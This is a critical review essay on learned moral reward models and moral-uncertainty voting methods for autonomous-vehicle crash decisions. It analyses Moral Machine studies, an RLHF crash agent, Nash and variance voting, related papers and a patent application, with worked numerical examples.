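Early work on learned moral scores mostly tried to describe people. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) tested how well a simple formula could predict 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. They gave each of the 20 characters a utility, added the utilities on each side, and subtracted one penalty if saving that side required a swerve and another if its pedestrians were crossing illegally. The Bradley–Terry formula turned the difference between the two sides into a probability. They called this 22-number model the hybrid because it combines utilitarian and deontological elements.

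The researchers also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters on the same information, without requiring it to add anything up. The network did worse than the simple model with little data, but better with enough data. The researchers looked for dilemmas where the two models disagreed most, worked out what the simple model lacked, added it, and repeated the process, which they called scientific regret minimization.

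Comparing the simple model with the network is safer than comparing it with the raw data. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 respondents had apparently chosen to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% made that choice. Agrawal and colleagues treat the odd result as noise, but chance alone could hardly produce it with 649 responses. A recording error or someone clicking repeatedly seems more likely. A researcher who tried to explain the result would have been looking for a moral principle that did not exist.

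The disagreements with the network were more informative. Many involved a jaywalking human in the car's path and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. To illustrate the error with invented numbers, suppose a human is worth 1.0 and a dog 0.2, with penalties of 0.4 for swerving and 0.8 for jaywalking. Saving the human scores 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.2 and saving the dog scores 0.2, so the model predicts that about 60% of people will let the human die. In one such real dilemma, the hybrid model predicted that 70% would do so, but the true figure was 30%. People seemed to follow a rule that humans come before animals, whatever the other circumstances.

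| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character utilities only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid of both | 75.6% |
| Hybrid plus the survey's six contrasts, such as human against animal | 76.0% |
| Hybrid plus further contrasts and interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| The most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is a rough upper limit on accuracy, because its predictions are based on the same answers they are tested against. About one choice in five goes against the majority for that dilemma, so a model that makes the same prediction for everyone cannot do much better than 80%. The improved formula also predicted choices as well as the network did, which is useful for anyone who wants weights that the public can inspect.

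Some dilemmas show complete reversals that are not visible in the small average improvement from 75.6% to 76.8%. For a psychologist these are small errors in a large dataset, but a car that maximised the hybrid score would always run over the jaywalker to spare the dog, against the wishes of 70% of respondents.

Agrawal and colleagues then tested three patterns in preregistered experiments with 2,086 people recruited online. In all 18 comparisons, people saved criminals over dogs 11% to 28% less often than they saved other humans. A reward model fitted to these choices could learn this exception to the preference for humans over animals as easily as the preference itself.

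Another pattern contradicts the assumption that utilities simply add up. If people choose between a girl and an old woman, adding the same adult woman to both sides should make no difference, because her utility cancels out. It made little difference when the child's side was crossing legally. When that side was crossing illegally, people penalised it more if an adult was with the child, presumably because they blamed the adult but not the child. The researchers had predicted four effects in this experiment, and three were statistically significant.

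The third pattern concerned crossings without a signal. Respondents treated the person they valued less almost like a jaywalker when the car was heading for that person. They gave the more highly valued person more benefit of the doubt.

Researchers have since used the method outside moral psychology. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes using Centaur, a large model of human behaviour, as the reference for refining a simpler theory of how people choose between products.

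Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, made the stronger claim that neural networks can learn a group's morality through observation. They compared a network with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that each person has their own moral weights and that these follow a bell curve within the group. The network did better when the weights were skewed. Giving the network eight answers from the person whose choices it was predicting did not noticeably help, so it was predicting the group rather than the individual.

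The researchers simulated their participants, though. They drew moral weights for 3,000 people at a time, loosely modelled on Danish users of the Moral Machine, and generated the answers with the same logistic formula that the Bayesian model uses. The experiment is a fair test of what happens when the bell-curve assumption is wrong, but it cannot show whether real people follow the formula. Agrawal and colleagues had already found cases in which they do not.

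### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice and colleagues went a step further by using a reward model to train their crash agent, the Ethical Decision Head.

The researchers began with a codebook of rules. One group of people wrote collision scenarios, a second group applied the rules to them, and the researchers revised the scenarios and rules until the second group's answers were consistent enough. The "utilitarian" label for each scenario is the manoeuvre that hits the fewest pedestrians. Of the 200 scenarios, 60 are labelled stay on course, 100 swerve left and 40 swerve right.

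The preference data came from two other people, recruited from a college population, who had never formally studied Kantian or utilitarian ethics. They saw pairs of possible outcomes and said which outcome in each pair was more ethically appropriate. The researchers fitted a neural network to these answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. The network takes the 40 numbers that describe a scenario, plus five that encode the action, and returns one score.

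The agent's reward combines this score with two others:

R = 0.3 · R(base) + 0.7 · R(learned) + λ · R(explicit)

R(base) covers hard safety constraints and gives the agent some guidance early in training, before the reward model has been trained on many comparisons. R(explicit) contains hand-written versions of the two moral theories, but it is switched off by default (λ = 0).

Before mixing the scores, the program subtracts the average from the learned score, divides by the standard deviation and caps the result at ±3. This keeps training stable, but a given gap between scores no longer corresponds to a fixed percentage of raters. If the learned scores have a standard deviation of 2, a gap of 1.10 shrinks to 0.55, and the weight of 0.7 reduces it to 0.39. How much the raters' 75% majority counts against a safety constraint therefore depends on how widely the other scores vary.

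The hand-written Kantian term is also an example of a formula that doesn't match its label. It subtracts 100 points if the car swerves and hits a pedestrian, and nothing otherwise, so there is no penalty for swerving onto an empty road. Under the Kantian label, however, every swerve is wrong.

The agent learns by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. In each round it makes 2,048 choices. For each choice, the program compares the reward with the one a second network predicted for that scenario, then makes the action more likely if the reward was higher than predicted and less likely if it was lower. PPO limits each change so that a few lucky results cannot drastically change the policy. For instance, if the agent swerves left with a probability of 0.30, raising that probability above 0.36 brings no further gain in that round.

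A small bonus for unpredictability keeps the agent trying different actions during training. In the test, it always takes the most probable action, so even a slight preference in its learned policy becomes a fixed choice.

Two million training steps amount to about 12,500 visits to each of the 160 training scenarios, or 976 full rounds. The program updates the reward model on 32 comparisons every 50 iterations. If an iteration means one round, the reward model had only about 19 updates in the whole run, apart from any warm-up. Mbrice and colleagues originally updated it every ten iterations, but then did so less often to reduce overfitting, in which a model memorises chance patterns in its data.

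The researchers trained a comparison agent without the reward model to find out where any failure came from. It peaked at 90.3%, compared with 42.5% on the test scenarios for the agent trained with human feedback.

### Did the agent learn human ethics?

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the agent with human feedback learned ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it. They report that it chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half of the scenarios, and attribute this to people's reluctance to actively redirect harm.

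The agent got 17 of the 40 test scenarios right (42.5%), while a program that always swerved left would get about 50% right. With only 40 scenarios, the 95% margin of error is about ±15 percentage points, so the agent may not be worse than that program, but it is clearly not much better.

The agent never swerved left, so its accuracy could not exceed about 50%, however well it judged the other cases. If the test set has the same mix of answers as the whole collection, about 20 test scenarios call for staying on course or swerving right, and the agent got 17 of them (85%) right. It therefore seems to have minimised casualties quite reliably except when that required swerving left. An agent with a different moral outlook would probably have made mistakes in all kinds of scenarios.

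The agent supposedly preferred self-sacrifice in "half of the scenarios", the same share in which the correct answer was to swerve left. Self-sacrifice is also an odd description of these errors, because the labels count only pedestrians. A car that sacrificed its passengers to spare people on the road would score as correct, and the agent was wrong only when it hit more pedestrians than it had to.

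Reluctance to act does not explain the pattern either, because it would make people prefer staying on course to any swerve, and the agent was willing to swerve right. The raters may have disliked swerving left because they imagined oncoming traffic there. That would be a genuine preference for protecting the car's passengers, which is the opposite of self-sacrifice.

Mbrice and colleagues' own training curves suggest a more ordinary explanation. During training, the learned reward levelled off while the true utilitarian result kept getting worse. The caption describes this as the reward model overfitting to "human preference noise". Noise is the part of the answers that does not reflect what people value, so this description is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent learned the raters' preferences faithfully.

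They have two pieces of evidence that the training program itself worked. One is the Kantian agent, which learned to stay on course in every scenario. They describe this as a check on the program, not as moral learning. But because staying on course is always the right answer, an agent that could not swerve left at all would also pass, so the check cannot rule out the fault that matters here.

The comparison agent is better evidence, since it used the same network and did learn to swerve left. This shows that the problem arose somewhere in the human feedback process. That process includes the two raters' values, their mistakes, the fitting of the reward model, the rescaling of its scores and the infrequent updates, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Mbrice and colleagues infer the raters' values from the agent's behavior, but counting the raters' choices would be the direct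 way to learn them.

The 90.3% figure cannot be the result of running the agent once through any of these sets, because it would correspond to 36.1 correct answers out of 40, 144.5 out of 160 or 180.6 out of 200. It could be an average over several runs, or the share of correct choices in a training round. It is also the peak of a long run, while 42.5% is a test result, so the two numbers do not measure quite the same thing. The difference is probably still real, because an agent that never swerves left could not get near 90%.

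The experiment shows that people who want a car to follow a particular moral theory should not expect it to learn that theory from human feedback. But it offers almost no evidence on the larger claim about how humans live their ethics.

### What a larger study would need

Learning these rewards requires more than two raters. Estimating a 75% preference to within five percentage points takes about 290 people for a single comparison. A reward model that shares weights between scenarios can be trained with fewer people per comparison, but more answers from the same two raters would only describe those two people more precisely.

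In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked 89 Dutch university students to make 24 choices each, about 2,100 in total. Each task offered two actions by an automated vehicle and the option of leaving things as they were. The outcomes differed in six respects: physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, legality, environmental harm and "fair innings" (whether the victim had already had the chance to live a full life).

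They fitted a multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options, and repeatedly held back a fifth of the data to test it. On average, the model predicted 63.8% of choices correctly. The questionnaire repeated at least one task to check whether people answered consistently. It also included at least one task with an option that was better in every respect, to catch people who were not paying attention. A study of the Ethical Decision Head could easily include both checks.

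Even this study omits a comparison that would matter for a car, between a minor injury to one person and the death of another. Gros and colleagues never put mild and severe injuries in the same task, because they expected physical harm to dominate people's choices. This let them measure the other considerations better, but using the fitted weights for the missing comparison would be extrapolation. They regard the model as a proof of concept and want to check it against realistic simulations.

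How researchers check the model matters as much to the claim about human ethics as the number of raters. They should first report how often the raters preferred the manoeuvre with the fewest casualties, and how often they agreed with each other. If the raters usually chose the fewest casualties and the agent did not, the agent has not learned their preferences. The researchers should also test the reward model on unseen comparisons before training any agent on it.

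As a control, the researchers could replace the human raters' answers with those of a program that always prefers fewer casualties. If the agent still never swerved left, the raters' morals could not be the explanation.

The researchers could also expose this problem by adding a mirror image of every scenario, with left and right exchanged. Unless the raters have a reason to treat the two sides of the road differently, their answers should switch sides too, and so should the agent's. Adding the mirror images would also balance the labels, because swerving right would be correct as often as swerving left.

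Finally, both agents should be evaluated on the same test, at the same point in training, over several runs with different random starting values. Cutting the margin of error from 15 percentage points to five would require about 375 test scenarios instead of 40. Reporting accuracy separately for each manoeuvre would have revealed the missing left swerve.

### A patent application

Some researchers already want to connect this kind of training to a real vehicle. Texas State University filed a US patent application in November 2025, which was published in May 2026. In *Integrating Human and AI Preferences in Autonomous Vehicles*, Rathore and Griffith (2026) claim a method that trains a reinforcement-learning agent on people's Moral Machine judgements and carries out the agent's choice to control an autonomous vehicle, for example by steering or braking. Further claims cover using Bradley–Terry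 strengths in the agent's reward and using a large language model to simulate moral reasoning.

A published patent application shows what the applicants want to protect, but not whether the patent office has accepted the claims, the method works on the road or any manufacturer uses it.

The inventors' related research is far from practical use in vehicles. *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Thapa, Griffith and Rathore, selected Moral Machine dilemmas that set one or two people against a larger group of up to five, and calculated a Bradley–Terry strength for saving the larger group. With only two options, the formula returns the percentage of people who chose each one. It becomes useful when people compare many outcomes in different pairs.

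Thapa and colleagues used the results as credences in utilitarianism for an agent in a small grid world that could move in four directions and throw a switch to divert a trolley. In most cases the agent saved the larger group, as most people would. They acknowledge that the Moral Machine data leave out degrees of risk, vehicle speed, weather and the state of the road, which a car would need to consider before steering or braking.

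## Agents that weigh several moral theories

A reward model reduces people's choices to a single score, whatever their moral reasons. Ecoffet and Lehman's agent instead has a separate score for each moral theory, and it must decide even though nobody knows which theory is right. Philosophers call this problem moral uncertainty, and Ecoffet and Lehman adapted their methods from the philosopher William MacAskill's work on it.

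Each theory i assigns a score, called its *choice-worthiness* Wᵢ(s, a, s′), to taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. Choice-worthiness works like a reward function, except that each theory has its own. Each theory also has a *credence* Cᵢ, the degree of belief in it, and the credences add up to 1. In an example from Ecoffet and Lehman's conference slides, the agent has a credence of 0.8 in utilitarianism and 0.2 in deontology. Letting a trolley hit five people scores −5 under utilitarianism, which counts all harm, and 0 under deontology, which in this model counts only harm that the agent actively causes.

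Someone has to supply the credences, and Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that designers could use their own beliefs or survey the people affected. During training, Ecoffet and Lehman draw the credences at random for each episode and give them to the agent as an input, so a designer can change them later without retraining the agent.

### The problem of units

The obvious way to combine the theories is to multiply each one's score by its credence and add up the results:

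R(s, a, s′) = Σ Cᵢ · Wᵢ(s, a, s′)

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can maximise this sum. Ecoffet and Lehman show what goes wrong in a grid world where a trolley heads for X people and the agent can reach a switch that diverts it towards one person. The theories score the two outcomes as follows:

| | Switch (hits one person) | Do nothing (hits X people) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
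| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

If the agent's credence in utilitarianism is C and X people would die if it did nothing, switching scores −1 in total and doing nothing scores −CX. The agent therefore switches when C is above 1/X, which is 50% for two people and 20% for five.

But the deontological score of −1 is arbitrary. It means only that switching is worse than doing nothing, and −10 would express the same preference in smaller units. With −10, the agent switches only when C is above 10/(X + 9), which is 91% for two people and 71% for five. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on both versions and got very different policies, although they regard the two versions as the same moral theory.

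Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that utilitarianism and deontology have no common unit. They acknowledge that a common scale may exist but be hard to find, in which case researchers could ask experts for scores or infer the scale from their judgements. If that worked, the weighted sum would be the right method. They recommend using it to merge any comparable theories, and voting only between the rest.

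Their voting methods follow a principle of *proportional say*, under which a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it assigns to actions.

### Nash voting

In Nash voting, a separate neural network votes on behalf of each theory. All the networks start an episode with the same budget, and every time step works like this:

1. Each network gives every action a positive or negative vote.
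2. The program multiplies the votes by the theories' credences and adds them up.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest total.
4. The program deducts the size of each network's votes from its budget.

If a network's votes exceed its remaining budget, the program reduces them to fit, and the network has no budget left for the rest of the episode.

In the worked example on the slides, the network for a theory with 20% credence casts votes of 1 for doing nothing and −2 for switching, at a voting cost of 3. The network for the other theory, with 80% credence, casts votes of −0.5 and 1, at a voting cost of 1.5. Weighted by credence, the votes total 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 for doing nothing and −0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 for switching, so the agent switches.

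Each network learns to cast the votes that bring its own theory the highest total choice-worthiness. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, in which no network could raise its theory's total by changing only its own votes.

The program applies credences to the votes because applying them to the budgets could make the result depend on how finely someone divides the theories. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of a theory's budget, and each theory's budget equals its credence. Deontology, at 40%, can cast a vote of √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and loses to utilitarianism, which at 60% can cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77. If a philosopher splits deontology into two variants with 20% each, and both agree about the case, their combined vote is 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 and they win.

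One of Nash voting's two serious faults is what Ecoffet and Lehman call *stakes insensitivity*. In a single trolley problem, neither network gains by saving its budget, so both spend everything on their preferred action and the theory with more credence wins. With a utilitarian credence of 49%, the agent lets the trolley hit ten people rather than divert it towards one. The agent became somewhat more sensitive to stakes when each episode contained two trolley problems and the number of people in the second was unknown in advance. A network could then gain by saving votes when little was at stake in the first.

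The other fault, *no compromise*, appears in a scenario with a third option, pushing a large man in front of the trolley:

| | Push (hits the man) | Switch (hits two people) | Do nothing (hits X people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is above 2, switching is the second-best option under both theories. Apart from small training errors, the Nash agent never switched, because the network with more credence could always make the agent take the option its theory ranked highest. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks without information about the opposing theory, the agent sometimes switched. This supports Ecoffet and Lehman's view that tactical voting is part of the reason the Nash agent never did.

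They also worry, though they did not test this, that a network might learn to steer the agent into situations where the stakes are high under a rival theory, so that the rival's network uses up its budget. In a car, that would mean driving towards dilemmas for tactical reasons.

Choosing a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, would be simpler but worse. It also rules out compromise, and even a theory with a credence of 0.1% would sometimes determine the decision. If the agent made a fresh draw for each of 1,000 decisions, a number a fleet of cars would soon reach, that theory would have about a 63% chance of determining at least one of them.

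### Variance voting

Variance voting removes the tactics by calculating each vote directly from the theory's own values:

Vᵢ(s, a) = (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total choice-worthiness, according to theory i, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its compromise policy. μᵢ(s) is the average of these values over all available actions. The variance σᵢ² measures how far the values lie from that average, and the program averages it over the states the agent encounters. The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted vote, Σ Cᵢ · Vᵢ(s, a).

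Multiplying a theory's scores by ten also multiplies σᵢ by ten, so the vote stays the same whatever units the theory uses. Ecoffet and Lehman also prove that casting exactly these votes is the best use of the budget in Nash voting if a network can choose only the scale and zero point of its theory's values, each vote uses an amount of the budget equal to its square, and the sequence of states is fixed.

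Take the choice between one person and X people, and suppose that X is equally often 2, 3, 4 or 5. Under utilitarianism the two actions differ by X − 1, so each lies (X − 1)/2 from their average. The variances for the four cases are 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 4. Their average is 1.875, which makes σ about 1.37, and the utilitarian vote for switching is

(X − 1) / (2 × 1.37)

Under deontology the two actions always differ by 1, so each lies 0.5 from the average and σ is also 0.5. The deontological vote against switching is therefore always 1. If v is the utilitarian vote for switching, the agent switches when C · v is greater than 1 − C, or

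C > 1 / (1 + v)

The last four columns of this table show the utilitarian credence above which the agent switches under each method.

| X | Utilitarian vote for switching | Variance voting | Nash voting | Weighted sum, deontology at −1 | Weighted sum, deontology at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 73% | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 58% | 50% | 33% | 83% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 48% | 50% | 25% | 77% |
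| 5 | 1.46 | 41% | 50% | 20% | 71% |

Variance voting responds to the stakes, as it should, but its thresholds also depend on which dilemmas the designer includes. Ecoffet and Lehman draw X from between 1 and 10, which raises the utilitarian σ to about 2.6. Saving five people then requires a credence in utilitarianism of 57% instead of 41%, even though the crash is the same, because the agent now compares it with crashes that involve up to ten people.

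The method also allows compromise. In the scenario with the large man, again with X between 2 and 5, an agent facing five people does nothing if the utilitarian credence is below about 18%, flips the switch if it is between 18% and 67%, and pushes the man if it is higher. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same pattern in training, where their agent flipped the switch when the credences were fairly similar and did so more readily as the number of people rose.

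### Learning to predict a compromise

Learning each theory's values separately can cause failures when a decision takes several steps. In one environment, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Under deontology, lying scores −0.5 and pushing −4, while utilitarianism is indifferent to the lie. Q-learning, a standard method, updates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow. When applied to each theory separately, it overestimates the utilitarian value of lying because it assumes that the push comes next. In many cases the agent lied, the deontological vote then blocked the push, and the trolley hit everyone anyway. A car could similarly steer halfway towards a bystander to make a swerve possible, then not complete the swerve.

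Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this with a method called Sarsa, which updates each theory's value using the action a′ that the agent really takes next:

target for Qᵢ(s, a) = Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a′)

With this change, the agent stopped lying without pushing, apart from rare errors near the boundary between the two choices.

Training can still fail to settle, because σᵢ depends on the states the agent visits, and those depend on its policy. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example with two first moves in which adopting either changes the variances so that the other wins. This did not happen in their trolley environments.

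### Options nobody wants

The worst fault of variance voting is that irrelevant options can change its result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Neither theory ever favours this action, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously switched.

In the worked example, adding the doomsday option raises σ from 1.37 to about 140 for utilitarianism but only from 0.5 to about 4.5 for deontology. The utilitarian vote for saving five people therefore shrinks much more than the deontological vote against it, and the credence in utilitarianism needed to save them rises from 41% to 89%. Removing any option that every theory rejects would fix this case, but the problem would return if someone added a theory that favoured doomsday, even one with a tiny credence.

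A designer could accidentally cause a similar problem by including in both theories' scores a penalty as large as the billion points that Mbrice and colleagues use to block braking. The two sets of scores would then have almost equal variances, and variance voting would reduce to the plain weighted sum, with its arbitrary units.

Some fault of this kind may be unavoidable. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that no deterministic voting system can meet three conditions at once: no single voter always decides, an option that everyone prefers to another beats it, and adding an irrelevant option doesn't change the winner. Variance voting provably respects unanimous preferences, so adding an irrelevant option must sometimes change its winner. Nash voting handled doomsday correctly, but Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, though they haven't proved, that it can violate unanimous preferences.

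The experiments are illustrations more than measurements. Each plot comes from a single training run of ten million steps. Nash voting was often unstable, and for unstable runs Ecoffet and Lehman chose the plot they judged closest to the equilibrium. The main faults follow from the arithmetic, so they do not depend on those choices.

### Credences from the Moral Machine

Thapa and colleagues tried both voting methods with their credences from the Moral Machine. They kept the choice between one person and X people (X from 2 to 5) and added one between two people and X people (X from 3 to 5). They removed the option of pushing a large man, which they considered unrealistic. The one-person scenario uses the same scores as Ecoffet and Lehman's. In the two-person scenario, switching scores −2 under utilitarianism but still −1 under deontology.

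They calculated the credence in utilitarianism separately for each pair of numbers, so one against two has a different credence from one against three. The agents chose as follows:

| People on the side track against people ahead | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | Switch | Do nothing |
| 1 against 3, 4 or 5 | Switch | Switch |
| 2 against 3 | Do nothing | Switch |
| 2 against 4 or 5 | Switch | Switch |

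Thapa and colleagues conclude that human preferences bring the agent's decisions close to those of people. For Nash voting in a single two-option dilemma, the method guarantees this. The theory with more than half the credence wins, and the credence is the share of users who saved the larger group, so the agent chooses what most users chose. If most users saved three people over two, a fully trained Nash agent would also have switched in that scenario, so the exception in the table is probably a training error. Thapa and colleagues note that the boundary between the two choices was less clear there.

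In the case of one against two, the Nash agent switched, which implies that most users saved the two. The variance-voting agent let the two die, presumably because the majority was smaller than the roughly 73% to 84% that variance voting requires, depending on the range of X in training. The agent was meant to follow human preferences, but it went against the majority and so reflected those preferences less faithfully than a simple vote count would have.

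The comparison with "random credence" gives little support to Thapa and colleagues' case. They report that agents with random credences chose to do nothing about half the time or more, and that agents with human credences did better. But Ecoffet and Lehman randomised credences to train an agent that could handle any of them, and did not propose that a deployed agent should pick its moral beliefs at random.

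### Does saving more people show belief in utilitarianism?

Inferring credences from votes assumes that someone who saves the larger group supports utilitarianism. Foot's tram driver is a counterexample, because his duty not to injure people is itself a reason to steer towards the one person. The Moral Machine's car with failed brakes is in much the same position, so a firm believer in deontological duties could save the larger group without supporting utilitarianism.

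The trolley survey in 42 countries supports the same conclusion. If its results were credences, people's belief in utilitarianism would fall by 30 percentage points when the dilemma changed from pulling a switch to pushing a person. A more natural reading is that people care about both how many die and how they are killed, and that the mix of reasons depends on the case.

Calculating a new credence for each pair of numbers has a similar problem. Adding a fifth pedestrian strengthens the utilitarian case for swerving, but it doesn't give a reason to believe more strongly in utilitarianism. The utilitarian score of −X already includes the extra person. If more users save the larger group as it grows, variance voting counts the higher stakes twice, once in the score and again in the credence.

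In some of the website's dilemmas, staying on course saves the larger group, so both theories in the model recommend it. Any such choices in the data would raise the utilitarian credence without providing evidence about which theory people favor when the two conflict.

Even if every user did weigh the two theories, the share who save the larger group would not measure their average credence in utilitarianism. Suppose each user decides by variance voting. When the choice is between saving one person and saving two, a user saves the two only if their credence in utilitarianism is above 73%. If 75% of users save the two, then 75% have a credence above 73%, which is compatible with many different averages.

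Researchers could make better use of the data by working out from the shares for X = 2, 3, 4 and 5 how many people have credences above 73%, 58%, 48% and 41%. They could then test whether the same spread of credences predicts what people do in the footbridge case. If it doesn't, people are not weighing these two theories in this way.

### What the score tables decide

The scores determine much of the result regardless of the survey data. In the one-against-X case, with X between 2 and 5, an agent using variance voting switches to save three people at a credence of at least 58%, four at 48% and five at 41%. The Moral Machine's country averages for sparing more lives correspond to roughly 70% to 80% of choices. Any credence in that range makes the agent switch in all three cases, so the survey data could change the outcome only for X = 2.

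The deontological row matters even more. It gives 0 to letting the trolley hit five people, on the grounds that the agent did not cause the harm. A designer who followed Foot's account of the driver would give −1 for hitting one person and −X for hitting X people. Both theories would then favour switching, so the credences would not affect the choice. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that their deontology may be biased towards inaction, and suggest changing its weight or adding other theories.

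The best defence of Ecoffet and Lehman's approach is that a credence can represent the fraction of an imagined electorate that favours a theory, as they describe it, rather than what anyone believes. The public's choices then determine how much weight each theory gets. This is more open than letting an engineer choose the weights, and anyone can check the calculation. It also allows compromise in cases with three or more options, where a simple majority vote could ignore everyone's second choice.

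This is a reasonable defence of using surveys, but it requires a different survey. To measure support for a principle, researchers would have to ask about the principle, for instance whether a car may ever swerve into a bystander who would otherwise be safe. They would also need one set of credences that applies to new dilemmas. Thapa and colleagues recalculate the credences for each dilemma and conclude that results from one scenario do not generalise to the other, so their agent has none to use in a crash the survey did not cover.

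### Later versions

Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues added justice as a third theory in *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). They draw on John Rawls and on the idea that people should get what they deserve. In their new scenarios, the agent can divert the trolley from a group of people crossing legally towards a jaywalker or an animal. They prefer variance voting because, under Nash voting, the agent's choices still did not depend on the number of people at risk.

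The justice score subtracts 1 point for actively causing a collision, 1 for harming a human and 1 for harming someone who is crossing legally. If the last two penalties apply to every person hit, leaving X law-abiding people in the trolley's path loses 2X points, while diverting it towards one jaywalker loses 2. The score then favours the larger group, much as utilitarianism does. Pradhan and colleagues were struck that the agent departed from deontology even though the two theories have similar weights, but these extra penalties are enough to explain it. The score has no term for the least advantaged, who are central to Rawls's theory.

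In *Eclectic Ethical Decision Making For Autonomous Vehicles*, Jasti, Griffith and Rathore, from the same research group, calculate the credences from the score tables instead of a survey. They treat each kind of harm as an unknown quantity, minimise the sum of these quantities under limits set by the theories' doomsday scores, and convert the solution into credences. With their scores and no negative quantities allowed, the solution is 1 for doomsday and 0 for every other harm. It is hard to see how this could be evidence for either theory.

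With these credences, the agent always switched in the one-against-X case. Jasti and colleagues count this as better performance because it saves more people, but that is the utilitarian standard, and an agent that ignored deontology would do best by it. They acknowledge that their agent's behaviour reflected only one theory and changed with the voting method.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) moves away from fixed credences by letting designers rank theories by priority. A lower-ranked theory matters only when the higher-ranked ones leave the choice open. In the paper's test case, the program must decide whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. The best utilitarian plan is to steal, while the best plan under an absolute theory is to wait. If the two theories have the same rank, the program uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure by the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson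 for assessing how a decision would look in hindsight under each possible outcome. Ranking removes the need for a common unit, but the top theory then prevails even when very little is at stake by its own standards.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) keeps the credences and adjusts them to the situation. Under one of its rules, which is deliberately cautious, a high credence cannot make up for a poor fit with the context, and a good fit cannot make up for a low credence. Because the credences must still add up to 1, lowering one theory's credence may raise another's. Adjusting for context could justify using different credences in different dilemmas. The study by Thapa and colleagues lacks such a justification, and without one, a different credence for every dilemma only restates the survey result. The designer would have to say which features of a crash make a theory less applicable, and critics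 could dispute the answer.

The patent application by Rathore and Griffith keeps the original approach, with a voting mechanism guided by credences from the Moral Machine and a language model that accounts for demographic differences in people's preferences. It also claims the step of assigning numerical severity weights to actions under utilitarianism and deontology. In the study by Thapa and colleagues, this step largely determined what the agent did.

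## How models represent cultural differences

Thapa and colleagues treated all Moral Machine users as one electorate, and Agrawal and colleagues also fitted their formulas to all users together. These pooled models use one set of parameters for everyone, so a respondent's country does not affect the result.

Researchers who want to preserve cultural differences in their models have three main options. They can fit a separate model to each group, fit a hierarchical model in which people or countries vary around a shared average, or fit a model to each person and combine the models with a voting rule.

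### What pooling does to two groups

Suppose that group A supplies 60% of the data and spares the younger person in 80% of its choices, while group B supplies 40% of the data and spares the younger person in 40%. The pooled rate is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

The Bradley–Terry gap is ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58 in favour of the young, so an agent that maximises the score always spares the young, regardless of where it drives. If group A supplies only 20% of the data and group B 80%, the pooled rate of choices favouring the young is 48%, and the agent always spares the old, even though preferences within each group are unchanged. The switch occurs when group A's share of the data falls below 25%, and on a public website that share depends on who visits.

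Separate models would spare the young in group A and the old in group B. With the original shares, they would match 72% of all choices, compared with 64% for the pooled model. The whole benefit goes to group B, whose matched choices rise from 40% to 60%.

Real countries differ less than this on any single preference. On average, respondents in every Moral Machine country favour sparing the young, so pooled and separate models would make the same prediction for a simple choice between a child and an adult. Reversals are more likely when two preferences conflict, such as sparing the young and sparing people who cross legally.

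Pooling has a stranger effect when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a car can hit a barrier and injure its passenger, hit an adult or hit a child. Group A, again 60% of respondents, thinks the barrier is the best outcome, then the adult, then the child. Group B wants to protect the passenger, so it ranks the adult first, then the child, then the barrier. Researchers ask everyone about all three pairs, and 100 people answer as follows:

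| Outcome | Wins against the barrier | Wins against the adult | Wins against the child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the barrier | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Hit the adult | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| Hit the child | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

When a program fits one Bradley–Terry model to these answers, it adjusts the scores until each outcome's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair comes up equally often, the model ranks the outcomes by number of wins. A Borda count, a voting rule that gives an outcome one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it, produces the same ranking.

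Here the fitted model predicts that about 58% of people would rather the car hit the adult than the barrier, when the true figure is 40%. The car would therefore hit the adult, although 60% of people would rather it hit the barrier. If the researchers had left out the questions about the child, the car would have hit the barrier. A pooled model can thus go against the majority because of a third outcome, in this case hitting the child, that neither group would choose.

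### Groups that borrow from each other

Separate models avoid this mixing, but they need a group label for every respondent and many answers from every group. In a model fitted to a country with only about 100 respondents, a few unusual answers could look like a cultural difference.

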